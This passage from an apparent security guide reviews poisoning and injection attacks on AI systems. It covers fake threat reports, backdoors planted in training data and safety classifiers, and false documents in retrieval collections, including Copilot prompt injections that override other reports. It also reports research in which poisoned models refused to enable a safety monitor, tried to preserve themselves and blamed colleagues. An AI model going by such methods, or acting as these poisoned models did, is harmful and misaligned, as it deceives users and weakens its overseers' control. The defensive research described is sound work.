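The averages make the defences look better than they are, because they include the two attack methods that hardly ever worked. For the other two, the average success rate fell from about 50% with no defence to about 24% with fixed answers. An attacker who can send many requests could also try several methods and needs only one to succeed.

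Marking the fields is meant to separate data from instructions, but it fails partly because the model receives the marks and the attacker's text as one stream of words and has to work out which is which. Fixed answers prevent the model from writing a misleading paragraph, but the attacker's text can still lead it to pick the wrong answer from the list. For a stricter separation, an ordinary program could extract facts such as the number of failed logins and pass only those to the model. This would leave out details that an investigator might need, including the text of the attack.

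These results come from one small, old model and artificial logs, so the percentages may be quite different for current models. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simple simulation based on earlier research, which predicted that direct commands would succeed 92% of the time in unprotected classification, but the real success rate was zero. That error is a good reason not to guess how current models would perform. Newer models may resist false approvals as firmly as this one resisted direct commands, but attackers may also find wording that nobody has tested yet.

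Pandey and Bhujang recommend that staff review important decisions and that the model cite the log fields that support any verdict of harmless activity. Reviewers need to see the original log entries next to the model's summary, because the summary alone can hide an attack. In the summary test with the 96% success rate, the model rarely labeled an attack "benign". It usually left the attack out, described it mildly or concluded that no action was necessary, so a program that checked only for "benign" labels would have missed nearly all the successful attacks.

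The factory could also let the model raise the priority of an alert but never lower it. A conventional detection rule that recognises an attempt to break into the database would still alert staff, whatever the model wrote. This removes most of what an outside attacker could gain by manipulating the model, but also much of the benefit to the factory, which wanted the model to reduce the number of alerts. A reasonable compromise is to let the model close minor alerts and require a person to close any that involve administrators' accounts, payment systems or backups.

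### Fabricated threat reports

Security teams also share threat reports, which describe how a group of attackers works and list signs of its presence, such as internet addresses and the hashes of malicious files (short codes computed from their contents). Many organisations load these lists into their firewalls automatically, and a language model can turn a report into a summary or a new detection rule. An attacker who publishes a convincing false report can therefore influence tools they could not reach directly.

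Someone could publish an analysis of an invented hacking group that lists the pump maker's real internet address among the group's servers. The factory's firewall would then block the address, and orders would stop. A report could also blame a real intrusion on the wrong group, so that investigators search for the wrong methods. If a report falsely describes a malicious file as part of a normal software update, a model that relies on it may dismiss alerts about the file. None of these attacks requires hidden instructions, because the model would be using the report as its owners intended.

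Attacks on automatic rule-writing are older than language models. Nelson and colleagues describe work by Chung and Mok on Autograph, a program that used traffic from suspicious machines to write rules for blocking computer worms (malware that spreads by itself). An attacker first misbehaved so that Autograph would mark their machine as suspicious, then sent traffic resembling that of ordinary users. Autograph wrote rules against this traffic, and those rules also blocked legitimate users. A false threat report could have the same effect, using written claims instead of staged traffic.

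A second report is useful confirmation only if its author saw separate evidence, since security companies often repeat one another's lists. The factory can also compare each new list with a fixed set of addresses it depends on, such as those of its bank and main suppliers, and have a person approve any rule that would block one of them. It could test other new rules for a few days by recording matches without blocking anything. This would show whether a rule affects normal business, but it would leave the factory unprotected if a real attack came during the test. Rules from a source the factory knows and can telephone may therefore deserve faster treatment than rules from an unknown website.

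## Poisoning the training data of language models

Developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can put up a page and hope that a developer collects it, and some of the Pravda network's millions of articles may have entered training data this way. But an outsider rarely knows which pages a developer will take, or when. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that hundreds of papers on data poisoning had assumed the attacker could already change the data. They described two ways for an attacker to remove the uncertainty: buying expired web addresses that a dataset lists, and editing a page just before someone copies it.

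### Buying expired web addresses

Many collections of captioned pictures are just lists of web addresses and captions, because storing the pictures would cost too much or infringe copyright. One of them, LAION-5B, has five billion entries that point to several hundred terabytes of data. Anyone who trains a model on such a list has to download the pictures from their original sites, sometimes years after the list's makers saw them.

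A website's owner only leases its domain name, the part of the address that identifies the site. If the owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and put a different picture at the old address. The caption in the list does not change, so an attacker can look for captions that suit their purpose. For example, the buyer of a bankrupt tool shop's domain could replace a picture of a pressure gauge with one of a clock, and every later download would pair the clock with the caption "pressure gauge".

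Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the pictures in each of ten collections for no more than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million pictures, 0.01% is 40,000. They replaced only 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model put a chosen image in the wrong category in 60% of attempts.

The attack affects only people who download the pictures after the domain has a new owner. To count these downloads, the researchers bought six expired domains from each collection and logged the requests. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they returned an error message instead of a picture. They also searched two collections for sites whose owner and pictures had both changed. The one suspicious site belonged to someone who had bought the unused domain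 to show advertisements, so they found no evidence of a real attack.

### Editing a page before a snapshot

Wikipedia, a common source of text for language models, forbids programs to collect its live pages and instead offers regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but whatever is on a page when it is copied stays in that snapshot permanently.

When Carlini and colleagues studied the English Wikipedia, the programs that copied it started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. They went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so the researchers could predict when the programs would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. About 32% of the corrections in their data came more than an hour after the edit being corrected. From these figures, the researchers estimated that an attacker could get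 false text into 6.5% of the articles in the copy. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

The researchers made no edits, and a real attacker would have less success because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals. But the English edition has more than six million articles, so poisoning even one in 10,000 would affect over 600.

### How dataset keepers responded

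After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six of the collections began to publish a cryptographic hash of every picture. Software that downloads a picture can calculate its hash and discard the picture if the hash doesn't match the published one. The researchers added this check as an option in the tool that had made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

The check also rejects pictures with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Site owners had probably resized or compressed most of the others. Turning on the check would discard more than half of the available pictures, which is a good reason to leave it off. Three large collections that appeared after the warning did not include such hashes.

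For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors correct in time from 50% to 90%. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

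Hashes do not protect against pages that were false from the start, and general web collections such as Common Crawl have no editors to correct them. An attacker who publishes enough pages and waits may still get some of them into the training data.

### 250 documents at every model size

Researchers used to express the number of poisoned pages an attacker would need as a share of the training data. On that view, large models would be safer than small ones, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would have to write more pages to reach the same share.

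*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in the largest experiment of its kind. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text.

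The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, which made 24 combinations. Because chance affects training, they trained each combination three times, producing 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and a run of random tokens. This was meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers tested the model on 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity is low for predictable text and high for random words. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had clearly deteriorated.

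The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. The table gives the results for 250 documents and the standard amount of text. The last column comes from charts that Anthropic published with its own account of the study.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Approximate rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
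| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the attack worked at least as well on it. As with the invented word in the spam filter, nothing in the clean text counteracts the poison. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which may offset any dilution.

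To check the result with a different behaviour, they taught a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The attack required more poisoned examples when many of them were packed close together.

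The team then continued training the German-switching models on only clean text. The attack success rate slowly fell from close to 100%. How fast it fell depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, but they tried only three mixtures and drew no general rule.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service. Without the trigger, the poisoned Llama models still refused harmful requests and did about as well as unpoisoned ones on standard tests.

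### What the 250-document study leaves open

The pattern showed no sign of stopping across the four model sizes tested. However, the largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues in larger ones.

Gibberish is also conspicuous and does limited harm, and earlier researchers had found it easier to plant than behaviour such as writing insecure code. The fine-tuning tests did produce a harmful behaviour, but in those tests the attacker poisoned the last stage of training. An attacker who publishes web pages from outside poisons the first stage, called pretraining, and developers then train the model further to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests.

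Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive that later training, and they describe earlier evidence as inconclusive. In one experiment, backdoors planted during pretraining to make models produce gibberish survived, but the larger models were trained on less text than developers would normally use. In another, backdoors survived better in larger models, but the researchers had not planted them during pretraining.

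Anthropic argues that the study helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker's main difficulty is getting any page into a training set. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could simply make it longer. This is a fair point about a single web page, but Carlini and colleagues' two methods provide such a guarantee. Anthropic also notes that the attacker has to act first, so the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. This helps only if the developer has a reliable way to scan for backdoors.

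A follow-up, *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, April 2026), found a similar pattern in classifiers that screen requests to a chatbot and block dangerous ones. Whether a classifier was fine-tuned on about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples, 32 poisoned examples were enough to make it pass almost any dangerous request that contained the trigger. On one of Anthropic's internal classifiers, 32 poisoned examples worked for 67 of 100 test requests and 128 worked for all 100, though the researchers ran each of those tests only once.

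The attacker in this study is an insider who can edit the examples and their labels. Some of the backdoors also made the classifier easier to fool in other ways, which testers might notice, but an insider could often avoid this side effect. The researchers recommend that companies restrict access to the fine-tuning data.

### False medical claims

An attacker may want a model to repeat a falsehood to everyone who asks, rather than only in response to a backdoor's rare trigger. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the tokens in the Pile, a widely used collection of training text, with false medical statements. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to repeat medical errors, but they scored as well as unpoisoned models on the standard tests for medical language models.

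In a collection of 260 billion tokens, 0.001% is 2.6 million tokens, about six times as much poison as Souly and colleagues used. The two studies measured different effects, so this ratio does not measure how much harder it is to spread a falsehood. But a false claim about a vaccine has to compete with true statements about the same vaccine, just as poisoned uses of "refinance" in the spam filter had to compete with the many messages that already contained the word. An attacker would therefore probably find it easier to plant a false claim about a rare disease than about a common drug.

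Alber and colleagues also proposed a defence that checks a model's answers rather than its training data. They compared the answers with a database of known relationships between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts, and caught 91.9% of the harmful content. A hospital could use this method on a model whose training data it has never seen. Such models are common because clinical researchers often build on models that others have shared, according to *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*.

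### Harmless-looking data that changes behaviour

Many developers screen training data and remove harmful examples. This works best when the examples resemble the behaviour the attacker wants, but training can affect a model's behaviour far beyond the subject of the examples. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When researchers then asked the model for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving them.

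A fact-checker could find the false advice about cars. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for data in which a checker would find nothing wrong. They instructed one of Anthropic's Claude models to write training data that would misalign a small research model, and let Claude practise against a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play.

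According to Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026), each training set could contain up to 5,000 examples. The researchers rejected any set in which the monitor flagged more than 10% of the examples or more than 100 in total, so the limit for a full set was 2%. They then tested whether the retrained model would sabotage a monitoring system, blame a colleague, try to preserve itself or plant faults in a program.

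One training set contained questions and answers about a school of natural beekeeping in which the keeper interferes with the hive as little as possible. After training on it, the model called a safety monitor a device for policing thought and said it would not switch the monitor on. In another set, an old wrestler taught a beginner never to admit that the fights follow a script. In tests, the model trained on this set evaded questions about what it was and blamed colleagues. The answers in the training sets suited the questions, so a reviewer reading them one at a time would have had no reason to reject them, and the harmful pattern emerged only over thousands of examples.

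The conditions favoured the attacker, because Claude had full access to the monitor and did not have to imitate real training data. The monitor is also only one of Anthropic's defences. An outsider would normally be unable to practise against it, but some companies screen their data with filters that anyone can download, such as Meta's LlamaGuard, and an attacker could practise against those in private. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a related attack, in which a language model with biased instructions writes text that looks harmless to both people and automatic filters. Fine-tuning another model on that text passes on the bias.

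### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

A company that distrusts part of its training data might test that part separately or dilute it with clean data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that testing the suspect part separately can miss a backdoor, and that adding clean data can create one.

In the main experiment, researchers told a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 answers, all plain lists of numbers with no German. Earlier work had shown that a model can pass a trait to a copy of itself through data with no visible connection to that trait. But a fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German.

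The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, a fresh copy of the model answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none that didn't. Longer training did not explain the change, because training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists, still without clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers.

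Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in two experiments where the poison did not come from another model. In one, the poisoned examples answered Michael's questions about birds with 19th-century names that are no longer used, and the model began to answer his other questions like a person of that time. In the other, they poisoned an image classifier with digits that each had a white patch as the trigger and a wrong label.

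| Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Effect of trigger, poison only | Effect of trigger, with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 number lists | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| 600 old bird names | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| 500 mislabelled digits | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

They explain the effect with a simple model in which two features of a prompt contribute to the trait:

trait = a × task + b × trigger

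For the number lists, the task is 1 if the prompt asks for numbers and 0 otherwise, the trigger is 1 if the prompt mentions Michael, and the trait is 1 for German. In the poisoned data the task and the trigger always occur together, so any a and b that add up to 1 fit every example. Training usually includes a mild penalty on large parameters, which in this explanation makes a larger than b. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, and a prompt mentions Michael but asks for a story, the task is 0 and the trigger contributes only 0.1, so the model answers in English.

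A clean example contains the task without the trigger, and its trait is 0. To fit it, training has to reduce a to 0, so only b = 1 still fits the poisoned examples. The name alone is then enough to produce German. The clean data contains no trace of the backdoor, but training on it makes the model associate the trait with the trigger instead of the task.

This account also explains why the kind of clean data matters. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones in task and format. Unrelated instructions and answers did not produce it on their own, and it did not appear when the researchers removed Michael's name from the poisoned lists. It also did not appear when they used too few poisoned examples, however much clean data they added.

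All of these experiments used small models, and the German answers were harmless. In a test closer to a real safety problem, the poisoned examples showed an assistant following instructions to game the criteria used to grade its work. Under the same instructions, a model trained only on poisoned data gave misaligned answers to other questions 6.7% of the time, about as often as before training. Replacing 80% of the poisoned examples with clean ones raised the rate to 15.7%, a much weaker effect than the German one.

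Timing may explain the apparent conflict between this result and Souly and colleagues' finding that further clean training weakens a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did their clean training after the poisoned training had ended, while Clarke and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned examples, so the model was repeatedly trained on the poisoned examples and had to learn a pattern that fitted both.

### Poisoning as protest

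Some people poison training data openly because they object to how AI companies obtain it, or to AI itself. Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, tries to feed AI companies' web crawlers (programs that collect pages) data that damages the companies' models. Futurism reported that a source told The Register the project's members work for major US AI companies.

Artists have had their own tools for longer. Researchers at the University of Chicago developed Glaze, which changes a picture slightly so that a model learns the wrong style from it, and Nightshade, which can make a model associate a word with the wrong kind of picture. Nightshade's makers say they aim to make training on unlicensed pictures expensive enough that developers would rather pay for licences.

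The best argument for such tools is that crawlers often ignore requests to stay away. Website owners can publish a file making this request, but Carlini and colleagues observed that the programs that download picture datasets ignore it. Artists who poison their own pictures harm only developers who train on them, and those developers can avoid the damage by leaving the pictures alone. Supporters of Poison Fountain could add that if a technology endangers everyone, people outside the companies need some way to slow it down.

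However, people who publish poisoned data cannot choose who collects it. University researchers and small developers use the same web pages as the largest companies but have less money to filter them. If a damaged model gives bad medical advice or writes faulty software, it harms its users, most of whom had no part in collecting the data. These objections apply more strongly to Poison Fountain, which is meant to damage models in general, than to an artist protecting particular pictures.

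Making a model worse in general is also much harder than planting a backdoor. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment had no noticeable effect unless the trigger appeared, so a protest on that scale would leave ordinary users' answers unchanged. To make a model worse at everything, protesters would need enough poisoned text to outweigh the good text on every subject, and developers could remove much of it once they recognised its source. Poison Fountain is therefore more likely to raise the cost of filtering than to ruin a large model.

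### Fine-tuning on a small company dataset

Suppose the factory fine-tunes its AI assistant on 5,000 past exchanges between its staff and suppliers. The factory cannot inspect the text that the original model was trained on, so it has to rely on the developer to check it. But the factory controls its own examples, and they are few enough to protect properly.

The experiments suggest that the factory should consider the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Thirty-two poisoned exchanges would be only 0.64% of its data, but Bowers and colleagues created a working backdoor with a similar number. A supplier could easily send that many emails in a year but would not control the staff's replies, and attacks without control of the answers usually need more examples. An employee who can edit both sides of an exchange is a greater danger, so the factory should let few people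 change the file and record who changed what.

Spot checks are weak protection against so few examples. A reviewer who read 50 of the 5,000 at random would have about a 28% chance of seeing any of the 32, and one who read 500 would have about a 97% chance. At half a minute each, someone could read all 5,000 in about a working week. A full read would expose strange phrases and wrong answers, but not a pattern like the one in the beekeeping texts. The factory could also limit each outside sender to ten exchanges. An attacker who needed 32 would then have to pose as at least four suppliers.

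The factory should test the model trained on the complete mixture, since Clarke and colleagues found that a suspicious batch can look harmless on its own. It can ask the original and fine-tuned models the same questions and look for unexplained differences. Some questions should have nothing to do with suppliers, because the model trained on bad advice about cars also gave a bad answer to a question about money. Others should repeat names and phrases that occur often in the training data, in case one of them has become a trigger.

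Such differences would not always be evidence of an attack. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes ordinary-looking examples that weaken a model's safety training, and lists records of failed software operations and very direct answers as possible sources. The factory could produce both without anyone intending harm.

If the factory finds poisoned exchanges, adding more good ones is the wrong remedy because they may strengthen the backdoor. OpenAI found that further training on correct answers pushed a misaligned model back towards good behaviour, but a backdoor could survive this training and go undetected in tests. Deleting the suspect examples and fine-tuning a fresh copy of the original model is safer. With 5,000 examples, the factory can do this at little cost if it has kept the original model and a copy of the data from before each change.

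## Planting false documents in company knowledge bases and assistant memory

An attacker can influence the answers of an assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) by adding a false document to the collection it searches. This is called knowledge poisoning. It doesn't require changing the assistant's training data, and the false document can affect answers as soon as the system has indexed it.

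### How an assistant finds its answer

Suppose the pump maker runs an assistant that uses a language model to answer customers' questions from a shared folder. A program splits each document into short passages of, say, 100 words. A second model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a customer asks a question, the system turns the question into a vector too and ranks the passages by how similar their vectors are to it. The language model receives the question and only the top few passages.

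A common measure is cosine similarity. For a question q and a passage p, it is

(q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + …) / (length of q × length of p)

Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers with no simple meaning, but two are enough for an example. Here the first number measures how much a text concerns refunds, and the second how much it concerns time limits. The question "How many days do I have to claim a refund?" might become (0.8, 0.6). The genuine refund policy, which allows 30 days, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, so their similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

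The folder also stores attachments from customers' emails. A customer whose pump broke after eight months sends a document headed "Refund policy" that allows refunds for 365 days.

| Passage | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| False policy, 365 days | (0.70, 0.71) | 0.99 |
| Genuine policy, 30 days | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.96 |
| How staff issue a refund | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.80 |
| Delivery times | (0.00, 1.00) | 0.60 |

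If the system passes on the top two passages, the language model receives both policies and could base its answer on either. The customer has got the false policy retrieved, but the attack succeeds only if that policy also changes the answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the study that started this line of research, calls these two requirements the retrieval condition and the generation condition.

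The two conditions can conflict. A text that merely repeats the customer's question would rank first but contain no answer, while a persuasive false policy might be worded so differently from the question that the search never returns it. Zou and colleagues built each planted text from two parts, one to get it retrieved and one to produce the attacker's answer. On one set of questions, the first part alone was always retrieved but produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. The second part alone produced it 69% of the time, and the two together 97%. On another set, the second part alone was enough because it already resembled the question.

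### Five planted texts among millions

Zou and colleagues used three public question sets. Natural Questions and HotpotQA draw on Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO draws on web pages. Each set's collection held between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. The researchers chose 100 questions from each set, picked a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question in the collection. Their simulated attacker could not read the collection or query the assistant. With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the attack succeeded on 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO.

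The system retrieved five texts for each question, so nearly all the text given to the model was false. A separate test varied how many of the five were planted, which better shows what happens when a false policy is retrieved alongside a genuine one.

| Planted texts among the five retrieved | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
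| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that this method works only when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. One planted text can still succeed about half the time, because the other four retrieved texts may be on the right subject without answering the question. Similarly, the pump maker's folder may contain dozens of documents about refunds but only one that states the time limit.

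Retrieving more texts only partly protected the system against the attack. When it fetched 50 texts, of which at most five were planted, the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions. The planted texts appeared in the results for only 0.3% of 1,000 other questions and changed none of the answers, so a general accuracy test would not have revealed them.

### Access rights in office assistants

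In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) studied Copilot for Microsoft 365, a commercial product that answers employees' questions from a company's shared files. Their attacker is an employee who can create a document and share it with colleagues, as almost any employee can, but needs no rights over anyone else's files. Copilot reads the attacker's document because the person asking the question has permission to read it.

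Planting a false document for an assistant to use exploits what security specialists call a confused deputy problem, in which someone with few rights gets a program with more rights to act for them. File permissions control who may read and change each document, but not how much it may influence an answer. The model can therefore give a junior employee's note the same weight as the finance director's report.

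In the researchers' example, a regional manager reported rising sales, and a saleswoman shared a false report of falling sales. When a director asked about sales, Copilot presented both reports with a link to each, which would probably have made the director suspicious. The saleswoman then added a sentence claiming that her report overrode all others, a prompt injection that made Copilot present only the false report. A further sentence made it leave out the link to its source. Another, which marked the report as confidential, made Copilot refuse to answer, even though the genuine report was available.

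Deleting the saleswoman's false report may not remove its figures. If the director has saved Copilot's answer in a planning document, the figures also appear there under the director's name, and Copilot may later retrieve them from that document.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues demonstrated these attacks on the 2024 version of Copilot but did not measure how often they succeeded. Microsoft has since added protections against injected instructions, so the sentences used in the attacks may no longer work. A false document that contains no instructions is harder to filter because it looks like an ordinary document.

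### One document per question

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reports such an attack. The attacker adds one document per question and gives the model no instructions. The document says that the correct answer used to be accepted, invents events that overturned it, and claims that several authorities now support the false answer. In the paper's example, the question is who played Mr Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The planted document says that early cast lists named Greg Wise, the correct answer, but that newly catalogued contracts show it was Hugh Grant.

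A false refund policy could take the same form by describing the 30-day limit as the old rule. The genuine policy would then seem to confirm the false one, because it contains that supposedly old rule.

Lu and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of the same three sets on four small open models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. The ranges in the table cover all four models.

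| Question set | Genuine documents in the collection | PoisonedRAG's method, one document | ToxicRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115–127 | 30–46% | 86–91% |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 22–46% | 74–80% |
| MS-MARCO | 9,139 | 34–43% | 61–63% |

The advantage over the best earlier one-document methods was smaller, between 0 and 11 percentage points. The collections were also small. In the Natural Questions test, the collection held 100 planted documents and about 120 genuine ones. Nearly half of the retrieved documents were planted, most of them for other questions, so the model received less genuine evidence than it would from a real company's files.

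The MS-MARCO result is better evidence because that collection was much larger. The search returned a planted document for only 66% of the questions there, and the attack succeeded on about 62%. This suggests that the document nearly always changed the answer once the model had read it, and that retrieval was the main obstacle. Lu and colleagues ran each test once, on small models, and tried no defences.

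### Removing one passage at a time

A system can check the retrieved passages before it answers. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, published in July, had the model answer once with all the passages and then once more without each passage in turn. Each passage gets the score

(1 − s) + 0.5 × u

Here s is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and u is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is removed, or zero if it does not fall. The system discards the passage with the highest score and answers using the rest.

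Suppose the pump maker's assistant answers 365 days. Removing the delivery times doesn't change the answer, so s is 1 and the score is 0. Removing the false policy changes the answer to 30 days. If s is then 0.4 and u is 0.2, the score is 0.7, and the system discards the false policy.

Kumar and colleagues tested this filter on Natural Questions with false passages in 10% of the data. The attack success rate fell from 10.1% to zero. Training the search model to rank false passages lower reduced the rate only to 7.2% by itself. Each test condition had 33 to 190 questions that an attacker could target. Zero successes in 33 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 9%, so the result does not prove that the filter stops every attack of this kind.

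The attack was also weak, succeeding only about one time in ten with no defence. The researchers wrote their own false passages instead of testing PoisonedRAG's. They excluded injected instructions, attempts to sway opinions, and attacks that use the search model's internal parameters.

For ordinary questions, the filter's most obvious drawback is the extra computing. With five passages, the model has to produce six answers, although it can produce some of them in parallel. The filter can also discard the best evidence. If only the genuine policy states the time limit, removing that policy changes the answer most, so the filter may discard it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this risk. When false passages made up 30% of the data, the share of questions whose results included the genuine document fell from 31.8% without the filter to 27.4% with it.

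### Looking for agreement among documents

Another approach is to compare the documents with one another. RobustRAG, an earlier defence, has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers, so one false document cannot affect how the model reads the others. This method can fail when an answer requires facts from two documents.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, August 2026) keeps the documents together but first removes those that do not fit. A separate model processes the question alone, then with each document in turn. The system records how each document shifts that model's internal numbers and subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the shared subject. It then finds a central point among the remaining shifts using a form of median, which a few extreme documents hardly move. It discards documents far from that point, and the assistant answers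 from at most half of those it retrieved.

Quan and colleagues planted one false document among ten retrieved. Across three models and three question sets, PoisonedRAG's attack succeeded 32% to 61% of the time without a defence and 3% to 11% of the time with the RAGSentinel defence. The next table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B, including those for RobustRAG.

| Question set | Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy with no attack |
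|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 38% | 56% | 78% |
| | RobustRAG | 6% | 68% | 67% |
| | RAGSentinel | 3% | 68% | 71% |
| HotpotQA | None | 51% | 43% | 76% |
| | RobustRAG | 23% | 64% | 55% |
| | RAGSentinel | 6% | 60% | 61% |
| MS-MARCO | None | 32% | 60% | 86% |
| | RobustRAG | 6% | 80% | 79% |
| | RAGSentinel | 5% | 71% | 72% |

The loss on clean questions matters because most questions are not under attack. On HotpotQA, RAGSentinel lowers this model's accuracy by 15 points on clean questions and raises it by 17 on attacked ones. Judged by correct answers alone, it is worth using only if attackers target more than about 47% of all questions. If the attacker's answer does ten times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, that threshold drops to about 3%. Results varied between models, and Mistral 7B lost no accuracy on clean MS-MARCO questions. The pump maker could use the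 defence only for questions about money or safety and accept the risk on the rest, as Kumar and colleagues suggest for their own filter.

RAGSentinel also roughly doubled the time per question, from half a second to one second, while RobustRAG took about three seconds. Another defence in the comparison, TrustRAG, kept more accuracy on clean questions with this model but let 19% of the HotpotQA attacks through. It relies partly on information the language model learned in training, which is little use for checking a refund policy that wasn't in the training data.

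Quan and colleagues also tested RAGSentinel against attackers who knew how it worked, and it held up well. They did not test it against an attacker who could query the separate model and adjust a document until it passed. RAGuard and RAGSentinel appeared before ToxicRAG, so neither paper shows whether its defence would stop that attack.

### When the attacker writes most of the results

RAGSentinel's mathematical guarantee holds only if fewer than half of the retrieved documents are planted. In the tests, the attack success rate stayed below 14% with two planted documents among ten. With four or more, the assistant gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one. The centre of the retrieved group had moved towards the false documents, and the filter began to treat the genuine ones as outliers.

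The attacker needs a majority only among the ten documents that the search returns, so even a collection of a million documents does not protect against this attack. Six well-matched documents can be enough. The attacker may need even fewer if the system counts answers. If one retrieved document gives the correct 30-day limit, two planted documents give 365 days and seven do not mention a limit, the system chooses the false answer by two to one, although eight of the ten documents are genuine.

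Planting multiple documents that make the same false claim also defeats RAGuard's method. With two copies of the false policy in the results, removing either one leaves the answer at 365 days, so neither gets a high score. Kumar and colleagues propose repeating the process after each removal but have not tested whether that works.

Counting independent sources would be better than counting documents. The pump maker could let each author supply only one of the retrieved passages, so that a customer who emailed six versions of the policy would count as one source. This fails if the attacker can invent authors, which is one reason to require signed sources. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers have paid little attention to controlling what enters a collection. Of the 135 studies it reviewed, 42 mainly concerned attacks that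 plant content before the search, and only four mainly concerned defences at that stage.

### Tracing an answer to its source

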